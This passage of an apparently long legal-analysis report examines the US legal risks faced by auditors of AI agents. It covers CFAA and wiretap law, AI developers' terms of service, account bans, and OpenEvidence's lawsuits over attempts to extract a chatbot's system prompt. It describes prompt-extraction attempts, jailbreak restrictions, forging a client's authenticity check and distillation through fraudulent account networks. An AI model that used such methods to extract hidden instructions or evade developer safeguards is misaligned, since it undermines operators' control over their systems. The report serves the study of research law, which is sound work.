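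Amazon has since started warning users directly. In September it blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant, and told people who had used it to shop that continued access by an unauthorized agent violates its conditions of use. Such a message mainly reminds users of a contract, but a company could later cite it as the kind of notice that Facebook gave Power. An AI developer could show a similar message to customers who connect through a modified client.

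### The Justice Department's charging policy

Most auditors face less risk from criminal charges than from lawsuits. In May 2022 the Justice Department instructed federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the CFAA. It took its definition of that research almost word for word from the copyright exemption, but the charging policy is more favourable to auditors of AI agents because it does not require a lawfully acquired device or the computer owner's permission, and it expressly mentions online services.

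The policy guides only federal prosecutors. It gives defendants no right to rely on it in court, and it doesn't stop a developer from suing or a state prosecutor from using state law. It also has no effect on charges abroad, such as those under the United Kingdom's Computer Misuse Act. A later administration could withdraw it without congressional approval. In August 2026 the White House issued a memorandum that allows approved companies to carry out cyber operations against foreign criminals. *Policy Pulse* criticizes the memorandum for not amending the CFAA or mentioning good-faith research.

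Tests for political bias or commercial favouritism probably fall outside the policy's definition, as they do outside the exemption's. Another part of the policy may help, because it directs prosecutors not to bring a case merely because somebody broke the terms of a service open to the public. The department's announcement gave the example of fictional accounts on hiring, housing and rental websites, which closely matches the research in *Sandvig*.

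Under the policy, a person who receives and understands a clear written demand from the company to stop is no longer authorized. A security researcher who continues can still cite the instruction about good-faith research, but a researcher studying bias has nothing comparable to cite.

### On one's own machine

An auditor who unpacks or alters a program on their own laptop is not accessing a computer without authorization, because the owner of a computer decides who may use it. A licence that forbids reverse engineering may give the developer a contract claim, but the laptop still belongs to the auditor. On a machine owned by an employer or a client, the auditor needs the owner's permission, preferably in writing.

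Logging adds almost no CFAA risk, because the client would have sent the same requests anyway and the log is a copy of what passed through the user's machine. The extension in *BrandTotal* likewise collected data that had already reached the user.

Modifying the client is slightly different, because the altered program still has to contact the developer's servers. If it logs in normally and the server accepts it, the developer's main complaint would be that the auditor broke its terms. Forging the proof that Claude Code apparently uses to identify genuine copies would be harder to defend. A developer could call that check a gate in the *Van Buren* sense, and the auditor would have passed it by presenting a modified client as a genuine copy.

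Publishing a report is not access under the CFAA, but the auditor should still remove login tokens from any accompanying log. Another part of the statute forbids trafficking in passwords with intent to defraud, and a careless upload could raise questions even without that intent.

### On the developer's servers

A paying customer who sends ordinary messages to an agent is authorized to use the service. It is less clear whether a customer who persuades the agent to reveal its system prompt exceeds that authorization. The developer could argue that the prompt is off limits, like a locked folder. The customer could answer that they never entered any folder and only typed into the box provided, and that the model replied with text already in its context. The customer's argument seems stronger under *Van Buren*, at least where the only barrier is an instruction to the model, but the footnote about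 contracts and policies still gives the developer an argument. OpenEvidence has included CFAA claims in its lawsuits over such attempts.

Borrowing an account is risky under the CFAA, where liability depends on whether the person had permission. The Register's tolerant view of borrowed passwords concerned only Section 1201. In *United States v. Nosal* (2016), the Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction of a former employee whose associates used a current employee's login to get into his old company's database. She had agreed to this, but the company had already withdrawn their access. The court stressed that withdrawal, so a researcher who uses a colleague's account and has never been refused access is at less risk. Getting one's own account is safer still, if the developer allows it.

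Opening an account under a false name probably does not violate the CFAA when anyone can sign up. *Sandvig* and the charging policy support this. Opening one this way may well be a breach of contract, however, as hiQ's fake profiles were.

The answer could change if a developer checks who its users are. OpenAI, for example, offers its GPT-5.6-Cyber model only to people who pass strict vetting, according to *Policy Pulse*. An auditor who got in with an invented identity would be using a part of the service that is closed to the public, so *Sandvig* might be of little help.

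Access after a ban carries the most risk. Midjourney could have cited *Power Ventures* against Reid Southen, the artist who opened new accounts after being banned. Southen could have replied that closing one account for breaking a rule is not the same as banning a person permanently. That argument is plausible after an automatic suspension with no explanation, but hard to make after a letter from the company's lawyers. The court in *Power Ventures* also warned that neither technical tricks nor a third party's help would excuse continued access.

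*hiQ* helps a banned auditor only with material that needs no login, such as published documentation or a public chatbot demo. Otherwise, the auditor can keep studying the installed program and any old logs without connecting to the server, and can ask for permission to resume.

### Recording traffic under wiretap law

Interception also sounds like wiretapping. The federal Wiretap Act forbids using a device to intercept the contents of an electronic communication in transit. Violators can face up to five years in prison, and victims can sue for at least $10,000 without proving a financial loss.

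The Act allows a party to a communication to record it or to let somebody else do so. Someone who logs the messages between their own copy of Claude Code and Anthropic's server is a party, so they can consent to the recording. A developer might argue that usage data sent in the background passes only between its program and its server, so the user is not a party. This argument seems weak, since the data comes from the user's computer and describes what the user did there.

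One party's consent does not protect a recording made to commit a crime or a tort. An audit normally has no such purpose, though a developer might allege one if a competitor recorded traffic to steal trade secrets.

About a dozen states, including California, require everyone's consent for at least some recordings. California's rule on recording applies to confidential communications, and courts there have often held that written messages over the internet don't qualify because the recipient can easily save and share them. An AI company would find it particularly hard to claim it expected no record when its own program stores session histories on the user's disk.

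The situation is different when a log captures other people's messages. A proxy for a whole household or office can record the traffic of everyone whose device trusts its certificate, and the person running it is not a party to their conversations. The tutorial on Linux namespaces avoids this problem by confining the proxy to a single Claude Code process. A company that routes its employees' requests through a gateway should get their consent first, usually through a written policy they accept.

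Capturing unencrypted traffic on somebody else's wireless network is no safer. Google's Street View cars did this, and in *Joffe v. Google* (2013) the Ninth Circuit ruled that the lack of a password alone did not make the data open to the public.

If an agent reads email, its requests may quote messages from people who don't know about the audit. If those messages were already in the auditor's own inbox, logging the request probably doesn't count as intercepting them, because the Ninth Circuit requires the capture to happen during transmission. But publishing the log could breach the senders' privacy or a duty of confidence. An auditor can avoid this problem by using a test mailbox filled with invented messages.

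An outsider who captures conversations between a company's customers and its support agent has no such defence, unless one of the participants agreed. Publishing the transcripts would be a further violation, since the Act also forbids disclosing contents that a person knows or has reason to know came from an illegal interception. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protected a radio host who broadcast an illegally recorded call on a matter of public concern, but the host had played no part in recording it.

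## Facebook and the NYU Ad Observatory: terms of service against research

A researcher who complies with the DMCA, the CFAA and the Wiretap Act can still lose access to the product, because AI developers can close the account of anyone they think has broken their terms of service. Facebook provides the best-documented example. In 2021 it shut out a New York University (NYU) team that was studying political advertising, without having to go to court.

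### The extension and the demand to stop

Facebook's public archive of political ads revealed little about how advertisers chose their audiences. The NYU team had also shown that Facebook sometimes failed to label political ads, according to The Verge's *Facebook's ban of third-party researchers 'deeply concerning'* (2021).

Laura Edelson, a PhD candidate in computer science, and Damon McCoy, a professor, recruited volunteers from the public to install Ad Observer, a browser extension. It copied the political ads the volunteers saw on Facebook, along with the site's explanation of why they were seeing them. The researchers published the results on a website called the Ad Observatory. The method resembled logging an agent's traffic, since the extension only saved copies of ads that Facebook had already sent to the volunteers' computers.

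By October 2020, about 6,500 people were using the extension. That month, a few weeks before the US presidential election, Facebook wrote to Edelson and McCoy, saying that the extension broke the company's ban on scraping (collecting data from a website automatically). Facebook told them to withdraw the extension and delete the data by the end of November, but they refused.

On 3 August 2021 Facebook disabled the researchers' personal accounts. Bloomberg's *Facebook Disables Accounts Tied to NYU Research Project* (2021) reports that the company also disabled the project's apps and pages and cut off the team's access to its APIs, the channels it uses to share data with other software. The team also lost access to the political ad archive, according to Fortune (2021).

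The extension kept working. Julia Angwin, who interviewed Edelson for the news site The Markup, found it confusing that Facebook had acted against the researchers' accounts but not against the extension. One likely reason is that Facebook controlled the accounts but not the volunteers' browsers, where the extension ran. The researchers needed the accounts for other work. In *Facebook is obstructing our work on disinformation*, Edelson and McCoy (2021) wrote that they had to suspend investigations into Facebook's role in spreading vaccine misinformation and distrust of elections, and in the Capitol riot of 6 January.

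An auditor of an AI agent depends on an account even more, because the agent can't use the developer's model without one.

### Facebook's privacy argument and the regulator's reply

Mike Clark, a product management director at Facebook, defended the decision in a blog post. *Facebook is eager to be the arbiter of truth about itself* (Carroll, 2021) quotes him as saying the company had tried for months to give three of the researchers the access they wanted "in a privacy protected way". He also accused the team of programming the extension to evade Facebook's detection systems and of collecting usernames and links to people's profiles, according to Rappler's *Facebook disables New York University accounts studying political ads on platform*.

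Facebook had reason to be careful with user data. An academic's app had earlier gathered data on tens of millions of its users for Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle the resulting case with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator. But Facebook's privacy argument applied poorly to Ad Observer. The researchers replied that the names the tool saved were those of political advertisers, which Facebook itself published. Mozilla had audited the project's handling of privacy, and Mozilla's chief security officer wrote that Facebook's claims "simply do not hold water".

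Clark's post also said that Facebook had acted in line with its privacy programme under an FTC order, which suggested that the order required it to act. Two days later Samuel Levine, acting head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, told Mark Zuckerberg in a public letter that this was inaccurate, as Facebook had by then acknowledged. The order let Facebook make exceptions for "good-faith research in the public interest". ITPro's *FTC scolds Facebook for citing it in researcher ban* reports that Facebook changed its explanation to say that the researchers had broken privacy rules the company wrote in response to the order.

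The letter removed one of Facebook's justifications but did not restore the accounts. Levine hoped the company was not using privacy as a pretext, but wrote that it was not the FTC's role to resolve individual disputes between Facebook and outsiders. The researchers' lawyers, including the Knight First Amendment Institute, could only ask Facebook to reverse its decision, which the institute did in *Researchers, Knight Institute Call on Facebook to Reinstate Researchers' Accounts*.

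Suing over a closed account is difficult. In autumn 2026 the Ninth Circuit rejected a Canadian news site's claim that Meta, Facebook's parent company, had broken their agreement by cancelling the site's account. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Backs Meta In Publisher's Appeal Over Account Ban*, the court treated Meta as a publisher, which Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects from such claims. An AI developer might not get the same protection, because refusing to answer a customer's prompts is not obviously a decision about publishing somebody else's content. The developer would probably rely instead on its terms, which usually reserve a right to suspend users.

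### Whether a contract can forbid reverse engineering

A developer can also sue for breach of contract. The courts in *Sega* and *Connectix* held that copying a program to study it could be fair use, but neither case involved a user who had promised not to.

The opinion in *Bowers v. Baystate Technologies*, available on vLex, describes a dispute over a package of add-on tools that Harold Bowers sold for CADKEY, a technical drawing program. The package came with a shrink-wrap licence, which a buyer accepts by opening and using the product, and the licence prohibited any reverse engineering. Baystate, which sold competing tools, studied the package anyway, and a jury found that it had broken the contract.

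The Federal Circuit upheld that part of the verdict in January 2003. It held that federal copyright law did not override the licence, even though it had ruled earlier that reverse engineering could be fair use (WilmerHale's *Shrink-Wrap Licenses and Reverse Engineering* discusses both decisions). Judge Timothy Dyk dissented on this point. Mondaq's *Federal Circuit Reaffirms Copyright Does Not Preempt Contract Claim* quotes his concern that the majority's reasoning would let state law "extensively undermine" copyright law. If every seller can print the same ban on the box, the public loses, in practice, a freedom that Congress left to it.

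Most scholars who have written about the case agree with Dyk. But Gomulkiewicz, in *Fostering the Business of Innovation*, points out that courts have followed the majority opinion and argues that they were wise to do so.

One of those courts was the federal appeals court for several Midwestern states, in *Davidson v. Jung* (2005), a case whose facts are closer to inspecting an agent. Blizzard ran Battle.net, a service where people played its games against each other. Volunteers built a free alternative called bnetd, and they logged the traffic between the games and Battle.net to learn how the two communicated. They had clicked to accept terms that prohibited reverse engineering, and the court enforced those terms. It also found a violation of Section 1201, partly because bnetd let people play online without Blizzard's check for a genuine copy. Someone auditing Claude Code's traffic isn't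 building a replacement for Anthropic's servers, which should help with Section 1201 but doesn't defeat the contract claim.

The main counterargument is preemption, the principle that federal law overrides conflicting state law. Contract law is state law, and the Copyright Act expressly overrides state rights "equivalent" to copyright. Appeals courts disagree about whether a contract can create an equivalent right. In *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), a dispute over copied song lyrics, the Second Circuit held that it can, and that the Act therefore overrode the contract claim. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit enforced a licence against a man who had put a company's telephone listings online, although copyright did not protect the listings. It reasoned that a contract binds only the people who accept it, whereas copyright binds everyone. A guest post on Eric Goldman's blog,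 *X Corp. v. Bright Data is the Decision We've Been Waiting For*, says that the Ninth Circuit tends to side with *ProCD*.

The same post welcomes a broader version of the argument, that a contract should not be enforced if doing so would frustrate the purposes of copyright law. Judge William Alsup of the US District Court for the Northern District of California accepted this argument in May 2024. The social network X had sued Bright Data for copying public posts and selling both the data and the tools to collect it. Alsup's *Order Dismissing Complaint* dismissed X's claims. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit called the use of this theory against a contract claim groundbreaking.

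The ruling may not help auditors much, because X was trying to control the copying of other people's work. Skadden's *District Court Adopts Broad View* (2024) notes that X held only a non-exclusive licence to the posts, because users keep the copyright. Anthropic, by contrast, presumably owns whatever copyright exists in Claude Code and its prompts. An auditor could argue that a ban on reverse engineering protects ideas and functions that copyright leaves free, but that is close to Dyk's argument, which lost. An American auditor who has accepted such a ban should therefore assume that a court could enforce it. European Union law voids some of these clauses.

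### What a company can recover from its critics

In *Bright Data*, Alsup said that X would have to show how the scraping had harmed it, as well as prove a breach, because California law requires damage from a breach (MediaPost's *Judge Throws Out X's Claims Against Data Scraper*). OpenAI and Anthropic both choose California law in their consumer terms.

*X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate* is about whether that damage can include the effects of criticism. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) is a nonprofit that studies abuse and misinformation on social networks. According to the order of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, CCDH opened a Twitter (now X) account in 2019 and accepted terms that banned scraping without consent. For a February 2023 report, it collected posts from ten accounts that Twitter had reinstated, using SNScrape, a tool that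 runs searches on the site and saves the results. According to the copy of the order on FindLaw, it also obtained data through Brandwatch, a company that X described as a trusted partner.

After advertisers cut their spending, X sued CCDH for tens of millions of dollars in lost revenue. It didn't claim defamation, which would have required it to prove that CCDH had said something false. Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case in March 2024. He saw the suit as an attempt to punish CCDH for its speech, and ruled that X could not use a contract claim to recover losses caused by advertisers' reactions to the report.

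The Knight First Amendment Institute and other civil liberties groups had urged the court to dismiss the case, according to the Institute's *Federal Judge Dismisses Elon Musk's X Corp.'s Lawsuit Against Nonprofit Researchers*. They argued that companies should not be able to use contract claims to collect damages for harm to their reputation. *Elon Musk's Gifts to Web Scrapers*, a guest post on Eric Goldman's blog, describes the decision as more useful to scrapers than *hiQ* because the decision's reasoning applies easily to other disputes.

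X appealed. In their *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2024), filed that November, the ACLU, EFF and Knight First Amendment Institute asked the Ninth Circuit to affirm the dismissal. At a hearing in autumn 2026, one judge questioned X's claim for contract damages and another doubted that the nonprofits could be liable for publishing true information, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*. The court has not yet ruled.

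If the court affirms on this ground, publishing an accurate audit will carry less financial risk. Suppose an auditor breaks a developer's terms to show that the developer's agent favours certain companies' products, and customers leave because of the report. The developer would struggle to recover those lost sales through a contract claim. It could still claim for harm that the testing itself caused, such as the cost of handling the requests, and could ask a court to order the auditor to stop.

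Anthropic's consumer terms are designed to make such an order easier to get. Users agree in advance that breaking the rules on use would cause "irreparable harm", and they waive any requirement that Anthropic prove actual damage. Courts don't always treat such promises as decisive. Users also agree to cover Anthropic's losses and reasonable legal fees arising from a breach, which could deter an individual researcher more than the damages would. OpenAI's equivalent clause applies only to businesses and organizations.

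### What the terms of AI developers forbid

The terms that apply to an auditor depend on the type of account. Anthropic applies its consumer terms to Claude Code on the Free, Pro and Max plans, and its commercial terms to use through the API or a company plan. OpenAI also has separate terms for individuals and businesses. The table compares the rules for individuals in OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) and *Usage policies* (2026) and in Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) and *Usage Policy*. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks such policies, dates the current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* to 12 November 2026 (*Anthropic API Usage Policy*).

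| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | Terms: 1 January 2026. Usage policies: 20 November 2026 | Terms: 8 October 2025. Usage policy: 12 November 2026 |
| Reverse engineering | Banned, including attempts to discover "underlying components", except where the law protects it | Banned, including reducing the service to "human-readable form", except where the law protects it |
| Extracting prompts | Not named, but the bans on discovering components and bypassing safeguards may cover it | Not named, but the bans on jailbreaking and on obtaining unauthorized information may cover it |
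| Automated access | No automatic extraction of data or output | No scraping; no bots or scripts without an API key or permission |
| Building competitors | No use of output to develop competing models | No use of the service to develop competing products |
| Publishing tests | No ban, but a separate policy on sharing and publication applies | No ban |
| Exception for research | Evaluation and benchmarking allowed; "unsolicited safety testing" banned | Security research on systems one owns or has permission to test; jailbreaking only with prior authorization |

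OpenAI's rules on testing are hard to reconcile. Its usage policies allow research, model evaluation and benchmarking within limits, but also ban "unsolicited safety testing" without defining it. A university team that measures how often an agent follows malicious instructions on a web page is doing both model evaluation and safety testing. OpenAI may grant exceptions to approved partners, but an auditor then needs the consent of the company it is auditing.

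Anthropic's exception for security research applies only to the part of its policy about breaking into computer systems. The ban on jailbreaking is in a different part, about abuse of Anthropic's own platform, and has no matching exception. A researcher can therefore use Claude to look for flaws in their own web server, but needs Anthropic's authorization to attack Claude's guardrails.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI clearly bans users from logging their own traffic. Anthropic provides the setting that makes this possible, and copying requests that are already readable doesn't turn the program itself into readable form. Unpacking Claude Code and restoring its structure comes much closer to what the terms prohibit, and altering the client could count as bypassing a protective measure. OpenAI also bans modifying its services, but under its terms, open-source licences govern some of its software.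 That should protect an auditor who edits the published code of Codex.

The clauses on automation also affect ordinary audits. Testing for bias usually takes hundreds of similar prompts, so a researcher has to send them with a script, which Anthropic's consumer terms allow only with an API key or some other permission. A researcher who switches to the API comes under the commercial terms, which also restrict reverse engineering and competing products, according to ConductAtlas' *Use Restrictions and Competing Products*. The site found comparable restrictions on 267 of the 352 platforms it tracks. OpenAI's *Education Terms* apply the same list of bans to students and staff who use OpenAI through their university.

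The absence of a ban on publication helps auditors, though such a ban might have been unenforceable. The federal Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 generally voids standard contract terms that stop individuals from publishing reviews or assessments of a product's performance. It doesn't protect someone who reveals trade secrets.

Other developers have also given permission to test only to people they choose. Google's general terms of May 2024 banned jailbreaking and prompt injection except within the company's own safety and bug testing programmes. xAI's acceptable use policy of January 2025 allowed people to get around safeguards only if they belonged to an official red team (a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses) or had the company's approval.

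### Warnings and suspensions

Developers enforce these rules against people who probe their systems. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and showed users only a summary of the reasoning. OpenAI said at the time that it hid the full reasoning partly to protect its competitive advantage, and partly so that it could monitor the model's unfiltered reasoning without showing it to users. It emailed some users who tried to extract the full reasoning, telling them to stop or risk losing access to the model. One was Marco Figueroa, who managed a Mozilla programme that pays people for finding flaws in generative AI. OpenAI's current usage policies ban getting around safeguards to extract "protected reasoning".

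In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, saying that OpenAI's engineers had used Claude Code in breach of its ban on building competing products. OpenAI replied that AI companies routinely test each other's models. Anthropic said it would still give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, which suggests that it distinguished evaluating a product from copying it. Anthropic both made that distinction and had the power to suspend access.

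The closest case to inspecting scaffolding came in January 2026, when Anthropic began blocking outside programs that posed as Claude Code to run on Claude subscriptions. Its automated filters banned some users' accounts. Thariq Shihipar, the Claude Code engineer who later explained the hidden date marks, said Anthropic was reversing mistaken bans. He said such programs produced unusual traffic without the diagnostic data Anthropic uses to investigate problems. Anthropic's policy now prohibits reselling or otherwise providing access to Claude through services that misrepresent the client they use. An auditor who forges proof that a client is genuine for private tests may fall outside that wording, but could trigger the same filters.

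Midjourney's bans of the artist Reid Southen and Baidu's suspensions of the *Masterkey* researchers fit the same pattern. We can't tell from these examples how often developers suspend people for research, because companies rarely explain individual decisions and many users never publicize their suspensions. OpenAI and Anthropic both let users appeal, but Anthropic's terms allow it to suspend an account without notice if it believes the user broke them. Anthropic also forbids banned users from returning through a new account or someone else's, so returning as Southen did would be another breach. Some researchers have asked developers to promise not to suspend accounts for good-faith testing.

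### Why developers want these clauses

Of the reasons developers give, copying by competitors is the best documented. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes networks of fraudulent accounts used for distillation, which here means training rival models on Claude's answers. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed its prompts with ordinary customers' requests. When Anthropic banned one account, another replaced it. In its usage policies, OpenAI also cites a safety risk, because a model trained on another model's output can gain that model's abilities without its safeguards.

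SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that many critics called Anthropic hypocritical because it had trained its own models on text scraped from the internet. Anthropic answered that distillation is legitimate when it follows the licensing rules. The charge may be fair, but the copying is still real, and a developer that couldn't close accounts would have few ways to stop it.

Auditing and distillation can look alike from the server. Anthropic says it can recognize distillation from patterns of use, such as many variations of one carefully written prompt. A test for bias follows the same pattern, repeating one question with different names or political parties. Registering researchers in advance could help Anthropic tell the two apart more reliably, but a developer that knows which account belongs to an auditor could treat that account differently.

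Preventing abuse is a stronger reason for the bans on jailbreaking. A prompt that makes a model explain how to build a weapon works equally well for a researcher and an attacker, and the developer often can't tell which one sent it. Preventing abuse is a much weaker reason to ban reading a system prompt or logging the tools an agent calls.

The user privacy concern that Facebook cited also applies to some audits of AI agents. A tester who tricks a company's support agent into revealing customers' records has exposed those customers, whatever the purpose. But an auditor who records their own test account collects nobody else's data, so a developer would have a weaker privacy case against them than Facebook had against Ad Observer.

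## OpenEvidence's lawsuits over attempts to obtain a system prompt

In 2025 OpenEvidence, a Massachusetts company whose chatbot answers doctors' questions from medical research, sued three competitors. It accused them of improperly entering its system and trying to extract its secrets. OpenEvidence keeps its system prompt on its own servers, so an outsider's only hope of getting it was to ask the chatbot. All three suits ended before any court decided whether asking for a system prompt is illegal, but the filings show how each side would argue the question.

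### The alleged conduct

OpenEvidence lets anyone ask its chatbot two questions a week. Healthcare professionals get unlimited use of a more powerful version by registering with a National Provider Identifier (NPI), a number the US government assigns to healthcare providers.

OpenEvidence first sued Pathway Medical, a Montreal company with a similar product. According to OpenEvidence's *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* (2025), Pathway's co-founder Louis Mullie registered in September 2024 with the National Provider Identifier of a medical professional in Florida. That November he allegedly sent the chatbot dozens of messages that mixed medical questions with requests for its instructions, and at one point typed "Haha pwned!!" In a letter dated 19 December 2024, OpenEvidence told Pathway to stop. OpenEvidence said Pathway then used the platform once more, while OpenEvidence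 was still blocking suspected accounts.

Pathway Medical's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) describes a single 15-minute chat in which the chatbot kept telling Mullie that his requests were outside its scope, and he obtained nothing. Mullie, a licensed doctor in Canada, had no National Provider Identifier (NPI) of his own and opened the account under his real name. Pathway also accused OpenEvidence's technical lead of posing as a doctor to try Pathway's product, and called such testing common in the industry.

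OpenEvidence filed the other two suits in June 2025. One was against Doximity, an online network for American doctors that has its own AI tools. *Health Tech Startup Alleges Doximity Used Prompt Injection* reports the allegation that Doximity's engineers posed as doctors to manipulate OpenEvidence's chatbot. The other suit, in northern California, accused Veracity Health of breaking the terms of service to access the product and obtain information from it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025).

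### When a system prompt is a trade secret

The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act protects information only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. The information must also derive economic value from the fact that other people don't know it and can't readily ascertain it by proper means. Information is readily ascertainable if a competitor could find it quickly and cheaply, for example by reading a public document or simply looking at the product.

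OpenEvidence had a better case over its prompt than Anthropic would have over Claude Code's main prompt, which every user receives in readable form. OpenEvidence said only a handful of employees could see its prompt and all its staff signed confidentiality agreements. It also said it encrypted code, banned prompt extraction in its terms of use, and trained the model to resist requests for the prompt.

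Lawyers disagree about whether such measures are enough for a chatbot that the public can question. In Bloomberg Law's *Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit* (2025), law professor Camilla Hrdy argues that a company can't create a trade secret by banning reverse engineering and then releasing its AI to everyone. Eric Goldman expects a court to eventually decide that a developer did enough, even if a clever user can get past its defences.

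Goldman cites *duPont v. Christopher* (1970), in which photographers flew over a half-built chemical plant and took pictures that could reveal a secret process. The court held that this could be improper even though the flight broke no law, since duPont could not reasonably be expected to put a roof over a construction site. Anyone can now view such a site on Google Earth, so the same precautions might no longer count as reasonable. The standard for protecting prompts may change in the same way. Tricks for extracting them became widely known in 2022, and a developer that fails to block an old trick today has a weaker claim to secrecy.

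Pathway mainly objected that OpenEvidence had called its prompt a "blueprint" and a "crown jewel" but had never described the contents to the court, even under seal. A plaintiff has to describe a secret well enough to distinguish it from what everyone in the field knows. Pathway also pointed out that Anthropic publishes some of its system prompts, so prompts are not inherently secret.

Pathway also objected that it had not acquired anything. OpenEvidence described the attempts in detail but alleged success only "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for things they suspect but can't yet show. The Act defines misappropriation as acquiring, disclosing or using a secret, so a failed attempt to get one doesn't count. However, a court can issue an order against "threatened" misappropriation, which OpenEvidence also alleged.

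OpenEvidence therefore had a problem whether or not its chatbot revealed the prompt. If the chatbot refused every request, the refusals were good evidence that OpenEvidence protected the prompt, but nobody had taken anything. If the chatbot had revealed the prompt within 15 minutes, OpenEvidence could have sued over the acquisition, but Pathway could have replied that the prompt was readily ascertainable. A developer would have an easier case against someone who obtained a prompt only after weeks of skilled work.

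The value of the secret was also in dispute. OpenEvidence said its prompt reflected years of investment, but James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Bloomberg Law that system prompts are "a really thin layer of instructions to customize an existing model". The Act doesn't require a trade secret to have great value, so Grimmelmann's objection would probably have affected the damages more than the claim itself.

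### Whether asking for a prompt is reverse engineering

The Act's list of improper means includes theft, misrepresentation, electronic espionage and inducing someone to break a duty of secrecy. The Act expressly excludes reverse engineering, which the Supreme Court described in *Kewanee v. Bicron* (1974) as starting with a known product and working backward to learn how it was made.

Grimmelmann calls prompt extraction "a widely practiced form of AI reverse engineering". Perko writes in *Trade Secrets and AI* that Pathway makes the same argument, but the trade secret part of Pathway's motion relies on its two more basic objections. In letters before the suit, Pathway had compared the chat to benchmarking, or testing a competitor's product to see how well it performs.

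OpenEvidence accepted that benchmarking is proper and compared it to a soft drink maker tasting a competitor's drink. It said extracting a prompt was more like sneaking into the building to get the recipe. The comparison has some force, because a person who receives the exact text has not worked anything out. Reverse engineers also usually take apart something they have bought, whereas a hosted prompt never leaves the developer's computers. *Will AI Upend IP?* (Gershenson and Pope, 2026) explains that courts typically give a program's hidden architecture much more protection than the features its users can see.

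But a user who asks for the prompt has only typed into the box the developer provided. A model can't owe anyone a legal duty of secrecy, so getting it to reveal its prompt differs from persuading an employee to break a promise. Fabio Marino, an intellectual property lawyer, told Bloomberg Law that a person with legitimate access who asked the right questions could argue there was no misappropriation. This seems right for a plain request, but it is less convincing if the user falsely tells the model that they work for the developer, since the developer could call that misrepresentation.

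The number of queries could also matter. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a website offered free life insurance quotes to anyone, and the defendants used a bot to obtain millions of them. A federal appeals court held that taking so many was not automatically proper just because each quote was publicly available. A developer could cite the case against someone who reconstructs a prompt from thousands of automated queries.

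Mullie's registration was probably OpenEvidence's best evidence of improper means, because the statute lists misrepresentation as one. Pathway replied that he could have sent the same messages through the public version without an account. That would help Pathway only if both versions used the same prompt. OpenEvidence said the two versions ran on different models, so the NPI may have let Mullie reach something the public could not.

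Breaching a ban on reverse engineering in the terms of service does less to support a trade secret claim than using a false identity. In *Aqua Connect v. Code Rebel* (2012), a company downloaded trial software, accepted a licence that banned reverse engineering, and allegedly reverse engineered it. A federal trial judge in California dismissed the trade secret claim because, under the state's statute, reverse engineering alone is not an improper means. The federal Act has a similar exclusion, but it ends with "any other lawful means", so a developer could argue that breaking a contract is not lawful. Breaking a separate promise of confidentiality, such as one a tester signs before seeing an unreleased product, carries more legal risk because the promise creates a duty to keep the secret.

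### The CFAA, contract and circumvention claims

OpenEvidence based its CFAA claim on both the false NPI and the prompting. It argued that Pathway had no permission to enter as a healthcare provider and had then used deceptive messages to get information the chatbot was supposed to withhold. OpenEvidence put the cost of investigating and blocking the accounts at well over $5,000.

Pathway cited *hiQ v. LinkedIn* for the rule that the CFAA doesn't apply to public websites. That defence fits the version of the chatbot open to everyone better than the one reserved for professionals. Pathway also argued that it had obtained no information, but the chatbot's ordinary medical answers might count, because the statute doesn't require the information to be secret. OpenEvidence's letter of 19 December made any later visit legally riskier, because a similar letter was decisive in *Power Ventures*.

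OpenEvidence based its contract claim on terms that banned impersonation and attempts to circumvent protective technology. It also cited a ban on searching the platform with bots and similar tools, which applies poorly to messages entered in a chat window. Pathway answered that the site never asked unregistered visitors to accept the terms and that the chat caused no harm. But Mullie had registered, and Massachusetts courts can award a token sum for a breach that caused no measurable loss.

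In its circumvention claim under Section 1201, OpenEvidence treated the NPI check, the passwords, the account blocks and the model's built-in refusals as access controls. It listed the chatbot's answers among the copyrighted works that these measures protected. Pathway replied that logging in through a standard account is not circumvention, and cited the Copyright Register's 2024 recommendation about jailbreak prompts. Pathway wrote that such prompts "do not qualify as circumvention", but the Register's view was more tentative. No judge ruled on the argument.

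### How the suits ended

Doximity completed its purchase of Pathway on 29 July 2025 for $36.3 million, according to Doximity (2026). In October OpenEvidence dropped its suit against Pathway. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) reports that it did so without prejudice, meaning it could sue again, and that it planned to pursue the allegations in the Doximity case. On 31 October OpenEvidence told the California court that it had settled with Veracity.

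OpenEvidence had amended its complaint against Doximity two days earlier, adding Pathway as a defendant and dropping the trade secret claim (Doximity, *Commitments and Contingencies*, 2026). It may have dropped the claim partly because of the objections in Pathway's motion. It may also have preferred not to describe its prompt in court.

Both sides asked Judge Richard Stearns to dismiss claims against them, and he ruled on 22 January 2026.

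| Claim | Result |
|---|---|
| OpenEvidence: CFAA | Could proceed |
| OpenEvidence: breach of contract | Could proceed |
| OpenEvidence: unjust enrichment (keeping a benefit that in fairness belongs to someone else) | Could proceed |
| OpenEvidence: trespass to chattels (interfering with another's property) | Dismissed |
| Doximity: false advertising, Massachusetts consumer protection law and defamation | Could proceed |
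| Pathway: false advertising and Massachusetts consumer protection law | Dismissed |
| OpenEvidence: trade secrets and circumvention | Not in the amended complaint, so no ruling |

The amended complaint centred on unauthorized access to the platform. The court's decision to let the CFAA and contract claims proceed therefore doesn't establish that a person with a genuine account breaks the law by asking for a system prompt.

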